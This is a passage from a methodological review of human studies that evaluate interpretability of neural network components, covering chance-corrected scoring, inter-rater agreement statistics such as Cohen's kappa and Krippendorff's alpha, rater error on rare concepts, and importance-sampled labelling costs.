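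To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues repeated the test for two of the nine models. They kept the low-activation references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which give almost no information about the component. If the test measured only what people learn from the strongly activating images, accuracy should have been 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network (62 participants, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants, 51.3% to 55.9%).

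In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 (27 in the paper) for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. Colin and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use raw accuracy to compare models.

They are right about raw accuracy, but subtraction has a flaw of its own. If participants had answered every trial correctly for both models, ResNet-50 would get 40 points and ViT-B/32 would get 46.4, simply because ViT-B/32 had more room to improve. Dividing each gain by the room above its baseline avoids this:

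(83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 57.5%

(80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 56.9%

Now the two models are nearly tied.

The two corrections differ in what they assume about the trials that elimination solves. Suppose participants guess whenever they can't work out the answer. An accuracy of 83% then means that they worked out 66% of the trials, and 80% means 60%. In the control, they worked out 20% of the trials for ResNet-50 and 7.2% for ViT-B/32, presumably by elimination. The share they could have solved from the strongly activating images alone depends on how much the two groups of trials overlap:

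| Of the trials that elimination solves, the strongly activating images would also have solved | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 66% | 60% |
| The same share as of other trials | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| None of them | 46% | 52.8% |

Dividing by the remaining room gives the second row. Subtraction gives half of each figure in the last row, so the ranking is the same. The true figures probably lie between those in the first two rows, because a component with clear images at one extreme may often have clear images at the other. But the control alone cannot show where they lie, so the data do not show which model is more interpretable. A third version of the test, with only the strongly activating references, would help.

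Elimination is a legitimate way to make predictions for some purposes. Someone who knows that a channel never responds to corn knows something about it and can use that to predict correctly. It becomes a problem when researchers take accuracy as a sign that people know what the channel does respond to. Elimination also works in the intruder test, where a rater who sees that two passages belong together can rule those out, guess among the other three, and be right a third of the time.

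### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating wrong options. In both, participants see images and heatmaps that illustrate a latent. In the first task, they click where they think the latent is active in a new photograph. In the second, they describe the latent in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The answer key for the clicks is a heatmap made with a method called RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Some latents have one small hot spot and others are active almost everywhere, so a hit is worth more on some heatmaps than on others. The score tries to correct for this. Let *p* be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the one the participant clicked, and let *m* be the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

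s = 0.5 × p/m if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A participant who clicks on a pixel hotter than 95% of the image scores 0.95 if the heat is spread out (*m* = 0.5) and about 0.88 if it is concentrated (*m* = 0.8).

A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. But random clicks would score 0.75 − *m*/2 on average, which is 0.5 when *m* is 0.5 but only 0.35 when *m* is 0.8. The scale therefore somewhat underrates concentrated latents. People who don't understand a latent will also probably click on the main object rather than at random, and that may often be a good guess. The same control as before, with references from the middle of the ranking, would show how well that strategy scores.

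CLIP, a model that can compare text with images, scores each description's plausibility by how well the description matches small crops around the hottest point in each of the nine reference photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong latent's images score 0.19 on average. A language model scores agreement by how similar different participants' descriptions of the same latent are.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed at least four of six practice trials and all four attention checks and finished in a normal time. To choose latents, the team took one photograph from each of 559 categories and found the three latents that mattered most for classifying it. The results therefore describe latents that matter for recognising objects, not the average latent.

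Two of the six models were trained on labelled images, and the other four are foundation models, which were trained on much broader data. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on captioned images, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. All the models except ViT-S are about the same size. The table gives the medians of the first three scores, with the click score multiplied by 100.

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
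| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Every foundation model scored lower than ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Greater capability doesn't seem to explain this, though the evidence comes from only six models. None of the three scores was significantly related to how well a model classified images, divided them into regions or grouped the parts of an object. Scores did rise with how concentrated a model's latents were, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for clicks. The scale is unlikely to have created this relationship, because it tends to give concentrated latents lower scores.

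The choice of latents may have favoured the models trained on labels. All the photographs came from ImageNet, a collection sorted into object categories, and the team selected latents by their importance for telling those categories apart. A model trained on labelled objects may have particularly clear latents for that task. DINOv2 might do better on latents that matter for judging depth or texture.

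### Checking the answer keys

In the two-image task, the model's own activation decides which answer is correct. Clicks are scored against a heatmap, which only estimates where a latent is active, so a participant who clicks on the right place can still lose points. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC. The two methods largely agreed on the hottest places, but all six models scored 6 to 14 points lower with HSIC. This may be because participants had seen RISE heatmaps in the examples and learned to click where RISE would put the heat.

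ViT-B still came first, but its lead changed a lot:

| Model | Points behind ViT-B with RISE | Points behind ViT-B with HSIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| DINOv3 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| SigLIP | 14.6 | 16.0 |
| DINOv2 | 15.0 | 8.9 |

DINOv2 and SigLIP still appear harder to interpret than ViT-B when the answer key changes. The difference nearly disappears for CLIP and DINOv3, so the claim that all four foundation models are less interpretable is weaker than the first table suggests, at least for clicks. ViT-S also falls below both CLIP and DINOv3. RISE and HSIC both alter parts of the image, so they may share some errors, and their agreement doesn't prove that either is correct.

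The plausibility scores depend on CLIP, which is also one of the six models under test and might favour descriptions of its own latents. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that compare text and images. The new scores for individual descriptions correlated with the originals at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. ViT-B beat all four foundation models every time, and SigLIP always came last. CLIP, however, led the foundation models in the original scoring but fell well behind both DINO models when BLIP, one of the new scoring models, was used.

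Even with a different scorer, plausibility would still compare a description with pictures and never with the latent. If a latent is active on stingrays' eyes, "stingray" matches the photographs very well. In the paper's example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 against the full photographs. Against crops around the hottest point, the more specific description scores higher, but only by 0.29 to 0.261. Like recall, the score can't penalise a description for being too broad. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to test a sentence directly against the latents of these models.

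Clicks and descriptions produced similar rankings of the six models, with a correlation of 0.84 between click scores and plausibility. Colin and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that both tasks measure a stable property of the models. But the tasks are not fully independent, because participants saw the same RISE heatmaps in both, and the crops used to score descriptions were centred on the heatmaps' hottest points. An error in a heatmap could therefore lower both scores for the same latent.

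### Whether confidence and approval predict accuracy

Participants were most confident about DINOv2 despite its low scores, but its confidence rating was only 0.07 points higher than ViT-B's, which could be due to chance. More importantly, participants were about equally sure of their descriptions for the two models, even though the models' click scores were 15 points apart. A researcher who had collected only confidence ratings would have concluded that DINOv2 was as easy to interpret as ViT-B.

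Colin and colleagues did not test why this happened, but their results on concentrated latents suggest an explanation. They found that foundation models tend to have latents that are active over large areas and mix an object with its surroundings. Suppose nine photographs all show turtles in water, and the latent responds to a mixture of shell, water and light. A rater immediately thinks of "turtle" and so feels confident. But a click on the turtle's head may miss the area where the latent is most active, and another rater may feel just as confident about "underwater scene". Confidence would then reflect how easily people can name what the photographs show, which is only loosely related to whether they understand the latent.

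Confidence sometimes tracks accuracy. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, participants were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images, and among their correct answers they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Opinions can also understate how much images help. The same participants rated how intuitive they found the synthetic images for three channels, and the average was neutral, even though synthetic images raised accuracy from about 50% to 82%.

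*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) directly tested whether people benefit more from explanations they like. It studied explanations of a model's decisions, not of its components. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates predicted what the models would do, first without explanations and then with them. In one version of the test, they saw an input and the model's decision, then predicted the decision for an edited copy of the input. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the decision.

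The design addressed several of the shortcuts described above. Half of the model's decisions in the test were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by giving the true answer. They also had to answer every question. Each person's score with explanations was compared with their own score without them. Practice could still have raised the second score, since participants saw the same questions twice.

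Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For the film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the personal records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Hase and Bansal note that these results do not rule out a relationship. A gain of five points per step would add up to about 30 points over the whole scale, so the data are consistent with either a strong relationship or none.

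The comparison between explanation methods was mixed too. For the personal records, participants gave the highest ratings to LIME, which lists the details that counted most towards a decision, and it was the only method that clearly helped, raising accuracy by about 11 points. But an explanation that combined four methods got the second-highest rating and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, with a wide margin of error.

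Prediction tests like these measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's behaviour with the help of an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this as a measure of an explanation's usefulness more than of its faithfulness to the model's internal workings. Tests of single components have the same limit, since they give evidence of how well people can predict a component's behaviour but not of how the model uses that component.

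## Measuring agreement between raters

Many studies still ask raters for an opinion instead of a prediction, so the only check on a rater's answer is whether other raters agree.

### Correcting for luck

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Some of that agreement happens by chance. Two raters who each say Yes to 90% of latents without looking at them will agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

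Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if their answers were unrelated but each rater kept the same overall rates of Yes and No. κ is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

The two annotators in *From Input to Output*, who scored explanations of 40 latents for plausibility, worked without seeing each other's answers. They made the same decision, pass or fail, for 37 latents (92.5%), with a κ of 0.826. These figures fit only if one annotator passed 27 latents and the other 28 (or 13 and 12, if most explanations failed). Expected agreement is then

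(27/40 × 28/40) + (13/40 × 12/40) = 0.57

and (0.925 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) gives 0.826.

The same annotators also labelled how the concept that activates each latent relates to the latent's effect on the output. They used "Equivalent" for the same concept, "Shift" for a different but connected concept, and "Break" for no clear connection. They agreed on 28 of the 40 labels (70%), with a κ of 0.576. Expected agreement was about 29%, compared with 57% for the pass decisions, because chance matches are less likely with three labels than with two. With an expected agreement of 57%, the same 70% observed agreement would have given a κ of 0.30.

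The annotators must have used the three labels at different rates, because equal rates would have put expected agreement at 33% or more, not 29%. Working through the possible counts shows that at least 11 of the 12 disagreements went the same way, for example with one annotator choosing Shift where the other chose Equivalent. The annotators probably drew the line between two labels differently, which a clearer definition might fix. The paper also reports that a language model labeled 70.7% of latents with reliable descriptions at both ends as Shift or Break. If people disagree about where Equivalent ends and Shift begins, that percentage depends on whose definition the model's labels match. A disagreement between Shift and Break wouldn't affect it, because the percentage counts both.

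### When almost every answer is Yes

κ depends heavily on how often raters give each answer. Suppose two annotators again agree on 92.5% of latents, but each passes 95% of them. With 400 latents, each would pass 380 and reject 20, and they would both reject only five.

| | Pass rate about 69%, as in the study | Pass rate 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed agreement | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Expected agreement | 57% | 90.5% |
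| κ | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Agreement on passes | 95% | 96% |
| Agreement on rejections | 88% | 25% |

The last two rows show how often, when one rater passed or rejected a latent, the other did the same. If *a* is the number of latents that both raters pass and *d* is the number they disagree on, agreement on passes is 2a / (2a + d). Agreement on rejections uses the same formula, with *a* replaced by the number both reject.

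This also happens with real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined dogs' eyes and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed on 53 of 60 dogs (88%), but κ was only 0.18 because both vets answered Yes for 52 of those 53. When the team rearranged the data so that the shared answers were about half Yes and half No, κ rose to 0.77 with the same seven disagreements.

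Statisticians often call this a paradox, and some prefer other measures. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that one alternative, AC1, stays close to the observed agreement when most answers fall in one category. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and would be about 0.92 in the invented example. Another measure, PABAK, is twice the observed agreement minus 1, so it would be 0.85 in both columns and gives no information beyond the percentage of agreement.

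I think the low κ is useful to readers. Each annotator rejected 20 latents, but they agreed on only five, so a list of rejected latents would be an unreliable basis for studying them. The sample had so few bad explanations that it hardly tests whether the annotators can recognise one, so the low κ doesn't show that they were careless. Publishing the counts for each combination of answers lets readers see both points.

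Researchers can also raise κ by choosing a more balanced sample. The 40 latents in *From Input to Output* came from groups with low, middle and high automated scores. This sampling is a good way to test whether annotators can tell good explanations from bad ones, but the same two annotators might have a lower κ on a random sample in which nearly every explanation passes.

### Scores on a scale

Ordinary κ treats a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account:

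weighted κ = 1 − (average observed gap / average gap expected by luck)

A two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap under linear weights and four times as much under quadratic weights.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two graduate students rated 110 descriptions of attention heads and neuron layers as correct, partial or wrong, without knowing which AI agent had written them. One partly correct description said correctly that a head calculates the running fraction of tokens that are "x", but wrongly that it attends mainly to those tokens. The students' linearly weighted κ was 0.80 for these descriptions, 0.96 for whether an agent had worked out the model's overall task (62 items), and only 0.46 for whether a planned experiment would test the agent's hypothesis. For the first two ratings, the students compared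 a text with a known answer, since the components' roles were known in advance. The third had no such answer and relied much more on opinion.

When the students disagreed, the researchers used the lower score. This protects against giving the agents too much credit, but it also counts disagreement as failure. If two raters each accept 80% of descriptions and disagree on 20%, only 70% pass.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) has a similar form:

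α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by luck)

Krippendorff's α works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can use any measure of how far apart two answers are. Researchers often interpret its values using fixed cut-offs. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) calls values from 0.67 to 0.79 moderate, while *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) calls nearly the same range good. Kowalska and colleagues warn that the cut-offs for κ are somewhat arbitrary too.

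Correlation answers a different question, namely whether raters who score one latent higher than another do so in the same order or pattern. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, uses only the order. Suppose one rater gives ten latents the scores 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and a stricter rater gives every latent one point less:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 |
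| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Weighted κ, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's α, squared gaps | 0.68 |
| κ for scores of 4 or more | 0.40 |
| Weighted κ, linear | 0.33 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |

With a pass mark of 4, the first rater would report that 50% of the latents are interpretable, and the second would report 20%. The difference is realistic, since the strictest rater in Softmax Linear Units accepted only about half as many ordinary neurons as the other two. Correlation is good for checking whether raters rank latents alike, but it doesn't show whether they would report the same percentage.

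Two raters can rank methods in the same order and still reach different conclusions about them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), two annotators evaluated three ways of making a language model explain its answers as a particular person would. One annotator's results were 45.5%, 43.5% and 27.0%, and the other's were 46.0%, 45.5% and 45.0%. Only the first annotator found the third method clearly worse.

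The annotators who scored plausibility in *From Input to Output* probably did not differ consistently in strictness. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.865 and a quadratic κ of 0.841, and κ would have been well below the correlation if one annotator had been consistently stricter. The paper also reports that 92.5% of scores were within one point of each other. This is weaker evidence of agreement, because two people choosing evenly at random from a five-point scale would be within one point 52% of the time.

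| Measure | Suitable data | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage agreement | Labels from two raters | Luck |
| Cohen's κ | Labels from two raters who judge the same items | The size of disagreements |
| Weighted κ | Ordered scores from two raters | Whether raters agree at the pass mark |
| Krippendorff's α | Labels, scores or text from two or more raters | Differences that the chosen distance ignores |
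| Rank correlation | Ordered scores from two raters | Consistent strictness |

Researchers can also use Fleiss' kappa for labels from several raters. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends it to items that belong in more than one category. The paper recommends checking each category separately, because overall agreement can be high even when raters disagree on one category.

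### Small samples

An agreement figure from 40 latents is imprecise. The κ of 0.826 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 1, and one more disagreement would have lowered κ to about 0.77. A large number of ratings doesn't always make the figure precise. The two annotators in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* had a κ of 0.650 over 600 yes-or-no decisions, 12 for each of 50 texts. Decisions about the same text tend to be similar, so these contain less information than 600 decisions about different texts.

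Paulo and Belrose report a correlation of 0.87 between two people who took their intruder test on 40 latents. With only 40 latents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.77 to 0.93. Each person's score for a latent is also noisy, because it is based on only three to five prompts. With four prompts, the score can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and if a person would find the intruder 65% of the time in the long run, their score will typically differ from that rate by 24 percentage points.

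With this much noise, a correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high. If the latents' long-run scores vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible given the spread in the main experiment, two equally skilled people who saw different prompts would have an expected correlation of only about 0.6. Paulo and Belrose don't say whether the two people saw the same prompts, but this calculation suggests that they did. If so, part of the correlation comes from particular prompts being easy or hard for everyone. The correlation is then good evidence that people respond similarly to the same prompts, but weaker evidence that a few prompts are enough to measure how interpretable a latent is.

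### Agreeing on the wrong reading

Two raters who see the same misleading examples can easily make the same mistake. *From Input to Output* describes a latent whose 45 stored examples mostly showed the English word "the". When the researchers tried every token in the model's vocabulary, they found 22 that activated the latent, none of which appeared in the stored examples. They included "InThe", the Italian "nella" and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, which suggests that the latent responds to expressions like "in the" across languages. Two raters who saw only the stored examples would probably have agreed perfectly on "the" and missed the other languages.

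The κ of 0.826 has the same limit. It shows that the two annotators had similar standards for what is plausible, but not that the explanations they accepted were correct. A fluent but wrong explanation could have persuaded them both.

When each item has one right answer, disagreement between raters limits their average accuracy. If two raters agree on 70% of items, at most one of them can be right about each of the other 30%, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both raters could give the same wrong answer on every item.

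### When the component is ambiguous

Low agreement can come from the images being rated rather than from the raters. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, asked 110 people to name what they saw in images chosen to represent ten neurons of a CLIP model. Agreement was 0.79 for ordinary photographs but 0.21 for synthetic images designed to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. These figures are not corrected for chance, but chance cannot explain such a large difference. Carelessness is also unlikely, because the same group agreed well on photographs and nobody failed the attention checks. The synthetic images were the problem, and the neurons may have had a clear meaning in photographs.

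Other disagreements come from the component itself. For example, one careful rater might call a latent "turtle" and another might call it "underwater scene". Raters also disagree about polysemantic components and about sets of examples with no real pattern. In the BERT study, annotators disagreed far more often about random sentences than about the neurons' top sentences.

With three or more raters, researchers can often distinguish an ambiguous component from a careless rater. A careless rater will disagree with the others about many components, while an ambiguous component will divide raters who usually agree. Researchers can also ask people to rate some components again. If two raters who disagreed both repeat their original answers, they probably have different but stable readings, whereas a rater who often changes their answer may be guessing.

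Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement between raters, but they may also hide it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) acknowledges that researchers may interpret the same latent differently, so the team defined the categories before sorting latents into them. This makes the sorting more consistent, but if the definitions are poorly chosen, raters will agree on the wrong category.

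Removing unclear answers can hide ambiguity too. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants described two latents, one active on leafless branches and the other on water. The researchers excluded participants whose descriptions of both were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". Some of these people may not have been trying, but "I don't know" is a reasonable answer when a latent is unclear. Excluding it makes the remaining participants look more certain and more alike.

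### Comparing written descriptions

Written descriptions show whether two raters who both say Yes have the same pattern in mind, but it is hard to decide when two descriptions mean the same thing. Bocini counted two answers as matching if they were identical, if one contained the other, or if they were listed synonyms or words with similar spelling. The spelling rule allows for typing errors, but at Bocini's threshold it would also match "horse" with "house".

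Software can instead convert each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* measures how far apart the embeddings of different raters' descriptions are, so a lower spread means closer agreement. The spread was 0.251 for the new method of generating images and 0.264 and 0.292 for two older ones. The calculation gives less weight to descriptions from raters who found the images less clear, and those raters may disagree most. The numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the spread among descriptions of unrelated latents.

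Krippendorff's α includes such a comparison. If two descriptions of the same latent are 0.3 apart on average, and two descriptions drawn at random from the whole study are 0.6 apart, α is 1 − 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. But *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) warns that a poor distance measure can create apparent disagreement, and that the value of α does not show whether the measure is good. Researchers could check the measure by asking people whether the two descriptions in each of a sample of pairs mean the same thing.

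### How often papers report agreement

A convenience sample of sixteen papers from 2024 to 2026 gives a rough idea of current practice. In all of them, people judged components or explanations of components. The count covers only agreement figures published with the description of the human study, so it could miss some in supplementary material.

Only *From Input to Output* and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* report agreement between people corrected for chance. Paulo and Belrose instead report a correlation, Bocini reports the uncorrected agreement between answers, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the spread of descriptions from four people and two AI models.

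Agreement can't be calculated for another three papers because each latent received only one rating. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and *Jumping Ahead* assigned each latent to a single rater, and the two raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* decided on each rating together.

The remaining eight give no figure for agreement between people. *C²R* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead report how well people matched an automated judge or score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* had 21 and 16 participants, which was enough to compare them with each other. The other four report averages: *Sparse Feature Circuits*, *Explanations that Transfer*, *SAEExplainer* and *Local-Global Sparse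 Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026).

Raters can disagree widely without the average showing it. The three annotators in *SAEExplainer* used its explanations to pick the activating text from a pair, and averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50. They might have scored 44, 44 and 43, or 50, 50 and 31. The medical experts in *Explanations that Transfer* did well when the researchers averaged their predictions, but a single expert may have done much worse, because averaging cancels out individual mistakes.

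Using one rater per latent is sensible because it covers more latents with the same number of ratings, but a small overlap would preserve most of that advantage. In a study of 150 latents, having a second person rate 30 of them would add 20% to the number of ratings. If the raters agreed on 80% of the 30 and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, κ would be 0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.3. That estimate is too imprecise for comparing studies, but it would usually show if two raters were applying completely different standards.

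## Rater error, rare concepts and sample size

Raters also give wrong answers by accident. A crowdworker who checks 15 photographs for mountain goats in 15 seconds will miss a distant goat or mistake a sheep for one, with no bias for or against the component. These mistakes don't simply cancel out. If raters answer wrongly on a share η of latents, a true interpretable share *t* becomes

reported share = t(1 − η) + (1 − t)η

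With a rater error rate of 13%, a dictionary in which 75% of latents are interpretable appears to have 68.5%, and one with 20% appears to have about 28%. The error shrinks the gap between them from 55 percentage points to about 41. Rater error distorts results much more when raters are looking for something rare.

### What one "present" is worth

Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a mountain goat, and raters mislabel 13% of the photographs with a goat and 13% of those without. A rater will correctly mark 87 of the 100 photographs with a goat, but will also mark 1,287 of the 9,900 without one. Only 87 of the 1,374 marked photographs contain a goat, so a single "present" rating is correct about 6% of the time.

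More raters help quickly. If *p* is the share of images that contain the concept, and *k* raters all answer "present", Bayes' rule gives

P(concept is there) = p(1 − η)ᵏ / [p(1 − η)ᵏ + (1 − p)ηᵏ]

The 13% comes from a 2025 preprint of *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study with workers from Mechanical Turk. The final version puts the error rate at about 23%, which makes a large difference for a concept in 1% of images:

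| Raters, all answering "present" | Right, if raters err 13% of the time | Right, if raters err 23% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 6% | 3% |
| Two | 31% | 10% |
| Three | 75% | 27% |
| Five | 99% | 81% |

The formula assumes that raters err independently and equally often on every image. It also assumes the same rate for misses and false alarms, although false alarms cause most of the errors when a concept is rare. If raters missed 13% of goats but reported one in only 2% of photographs without goats, a single rating of "present" would be correct 31% of the time.

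The study's data conflict with these assumptions. Two raters who each err independently 23% of the time would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of images. Chance agreement on yes-or-no answers is at least 50%, so Fleiss' kappa could not exceed 0.29. But Oikarinen and colleagues measured 0.395 on images with known labels. The raters must have shared some of their mistakes, or made them much less evenly than the formula assumes.

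The team also tried a model in which the error rate averages 23% but varies across image-concept pairs. Under that model, when three raters all say that a concept found in 1% of images is present, they are right only about 10% of the time, because the image is often one that anyone would misjudge. The team kept the simple formula because it was slightly better at recovering known correlations. They were not sure why, but suggested that even nine ratings per image may be too few to estimate each image's error rate.

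### Scoring an explanation on every image

*Beyond Top Activations* compares methods that write explanations of neurons in vision models. It scores them by correlation, which passed both label tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, an earlier paper by three of the same authors:

ρ = (1/N) Σ āᵢc̄ᵢ

For image *i*, *a* is the neuron's activation and *c* is 1 if the image contains the concept named in the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. A bar over a quantity means it has been rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum covers all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, not just the top examples.

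Workers saw an explanation and 15 images, and clicked the images that contained the concept. They never saw the neuron's activations or judged whether it was interpretable, so they had no way to favour the neuron.

Rater error can lower this score so much that a perfect explanation looks nearly worthless. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 1% of images that contain a goat, always equally strongly. With perfect labels, the explanation "goat" has a correlation of 1. With labels from one rater who errs 23% of the time, the correlation is 0.13. Taking the majority vote of three such raters raises it only to 0.21.

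Cost is the other obstacle. Each task of 15 images cost $0.06 including fees, or $0.004 per image, so three ratings of all 50,000 images would cost $600 for one explanation of one neuron.

### Choosing informative images

A random sample of 180 images would be much cheaper, but for a concept found in 1% of images, it would contain fewer than two examples on average, and about one sample in six would contain none. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

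The best sampling rule picks each image with a probability proportional to |āᵢc̄ᵢ|, the size of its contribution to the correlation. Researchers can't apply it directly because they don't know *c* before people have labelled the images. The team estimated *c* with SigLIP, a model that can score how well a phrase fits an image, and then mixed in some random sampling:

q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

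Here p(x) is the probability of picking image x at random. In the analysis, each image gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). Suppose half of the sampled images come from the 1% with goats. Those images are 50 times as common in the sample as in the collection, so each gets a weight of 1/50, which brings their share back from 50% to 1%. The random part gives every image at least a fifth of its normal chance of selection, even if SigLIP doesn't detect the concept in it, so no image can have a weight above 5.

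Using a model to pick images seems fairly safe, because even a poor one did no harm on average in a simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues. They assumed no rater error and grouped 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP recognised their concepts. For the 1,059 neurons where it was almost perfect, 180 guided images gave an average error of 9% in the estimated correlation, compared with 68% for random images. For the 217 neurons where it did little or no better than guessing, the errors were almost the same (26.8% guided and 27.1% random). Sampling by activation alone, without a second model, also gave large gains over random sampling.

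### Combining the ratings

The team then used Bayes' rule to turn three ratings of an image into a probability that the concept is present. With a prior (the probability before anyone has rated the image) of 5% for every image and an error rate of 23%, two "present" answers out of three give a probability of 15%, and three out of three give 66%. A majority vote would record both images as certainly containing the concept. Using these probabilities raises the correlation for the invented goat neuron from 0.21 to about 0.35.

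The results were less clear-cut with real ratings. Replacing majority votes with this calculation changed the average scores for one of the two models by less than 0.005 and lowered them for the other. One possible reason is that the workers' mistakes were not independent.

Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that guided sampling cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold and that Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of ratings per image about 3-fold. Together they lower the cost of evaluating 1,000 combinations of neuron and explanation about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The preprint had reported reductions of 30-fold and 5-fold, and a fall in cost from $108,000 to $720. It used 90 images with two raters per image, while the final study used 180 images with three raters per image, so a study that copies the preprint's design will collect a third as many ratings as the final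 study did.

Even with 540 ratings per explanation, the team expected an error of about 25% in each correlation, or 20% with SigLIP's help. That error is tolerable when averaging over 100 neurons but large when choosing a single neuron.

### Five methods and 200 neurons

The study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. It tested five explanation methods, chosen using an automated evaluation. DnD and MAIA use large language models to write explanations, while CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are simpler. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but in this study it could use only one.

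The table gives the average correlations. "People only" uses a prior of 5% for every image, and "with SigLIP" uses SigLIP's estimate as the prior.

| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, people only | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
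| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests this is because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations, while DnD and MAIA focused on the strongest ones and often produced overly specific explanations.

Its lead over CLIP-Dissect depends on the prior. The published p-values are 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B-16 with people only, but 0.002 and 0.004 with the SigLIP prior.

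The comparisons with the other three methods are all significant at the 5% level, but making more comparisons raises the odds that at least one is significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can correct for this with Holm's method. With eight comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. After this correction, Linear Explanations is still ahead of INVERT and MAIA on both models in the people-only results, but no longer clearly ahead of DnD.

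### When the prior and the method share a model

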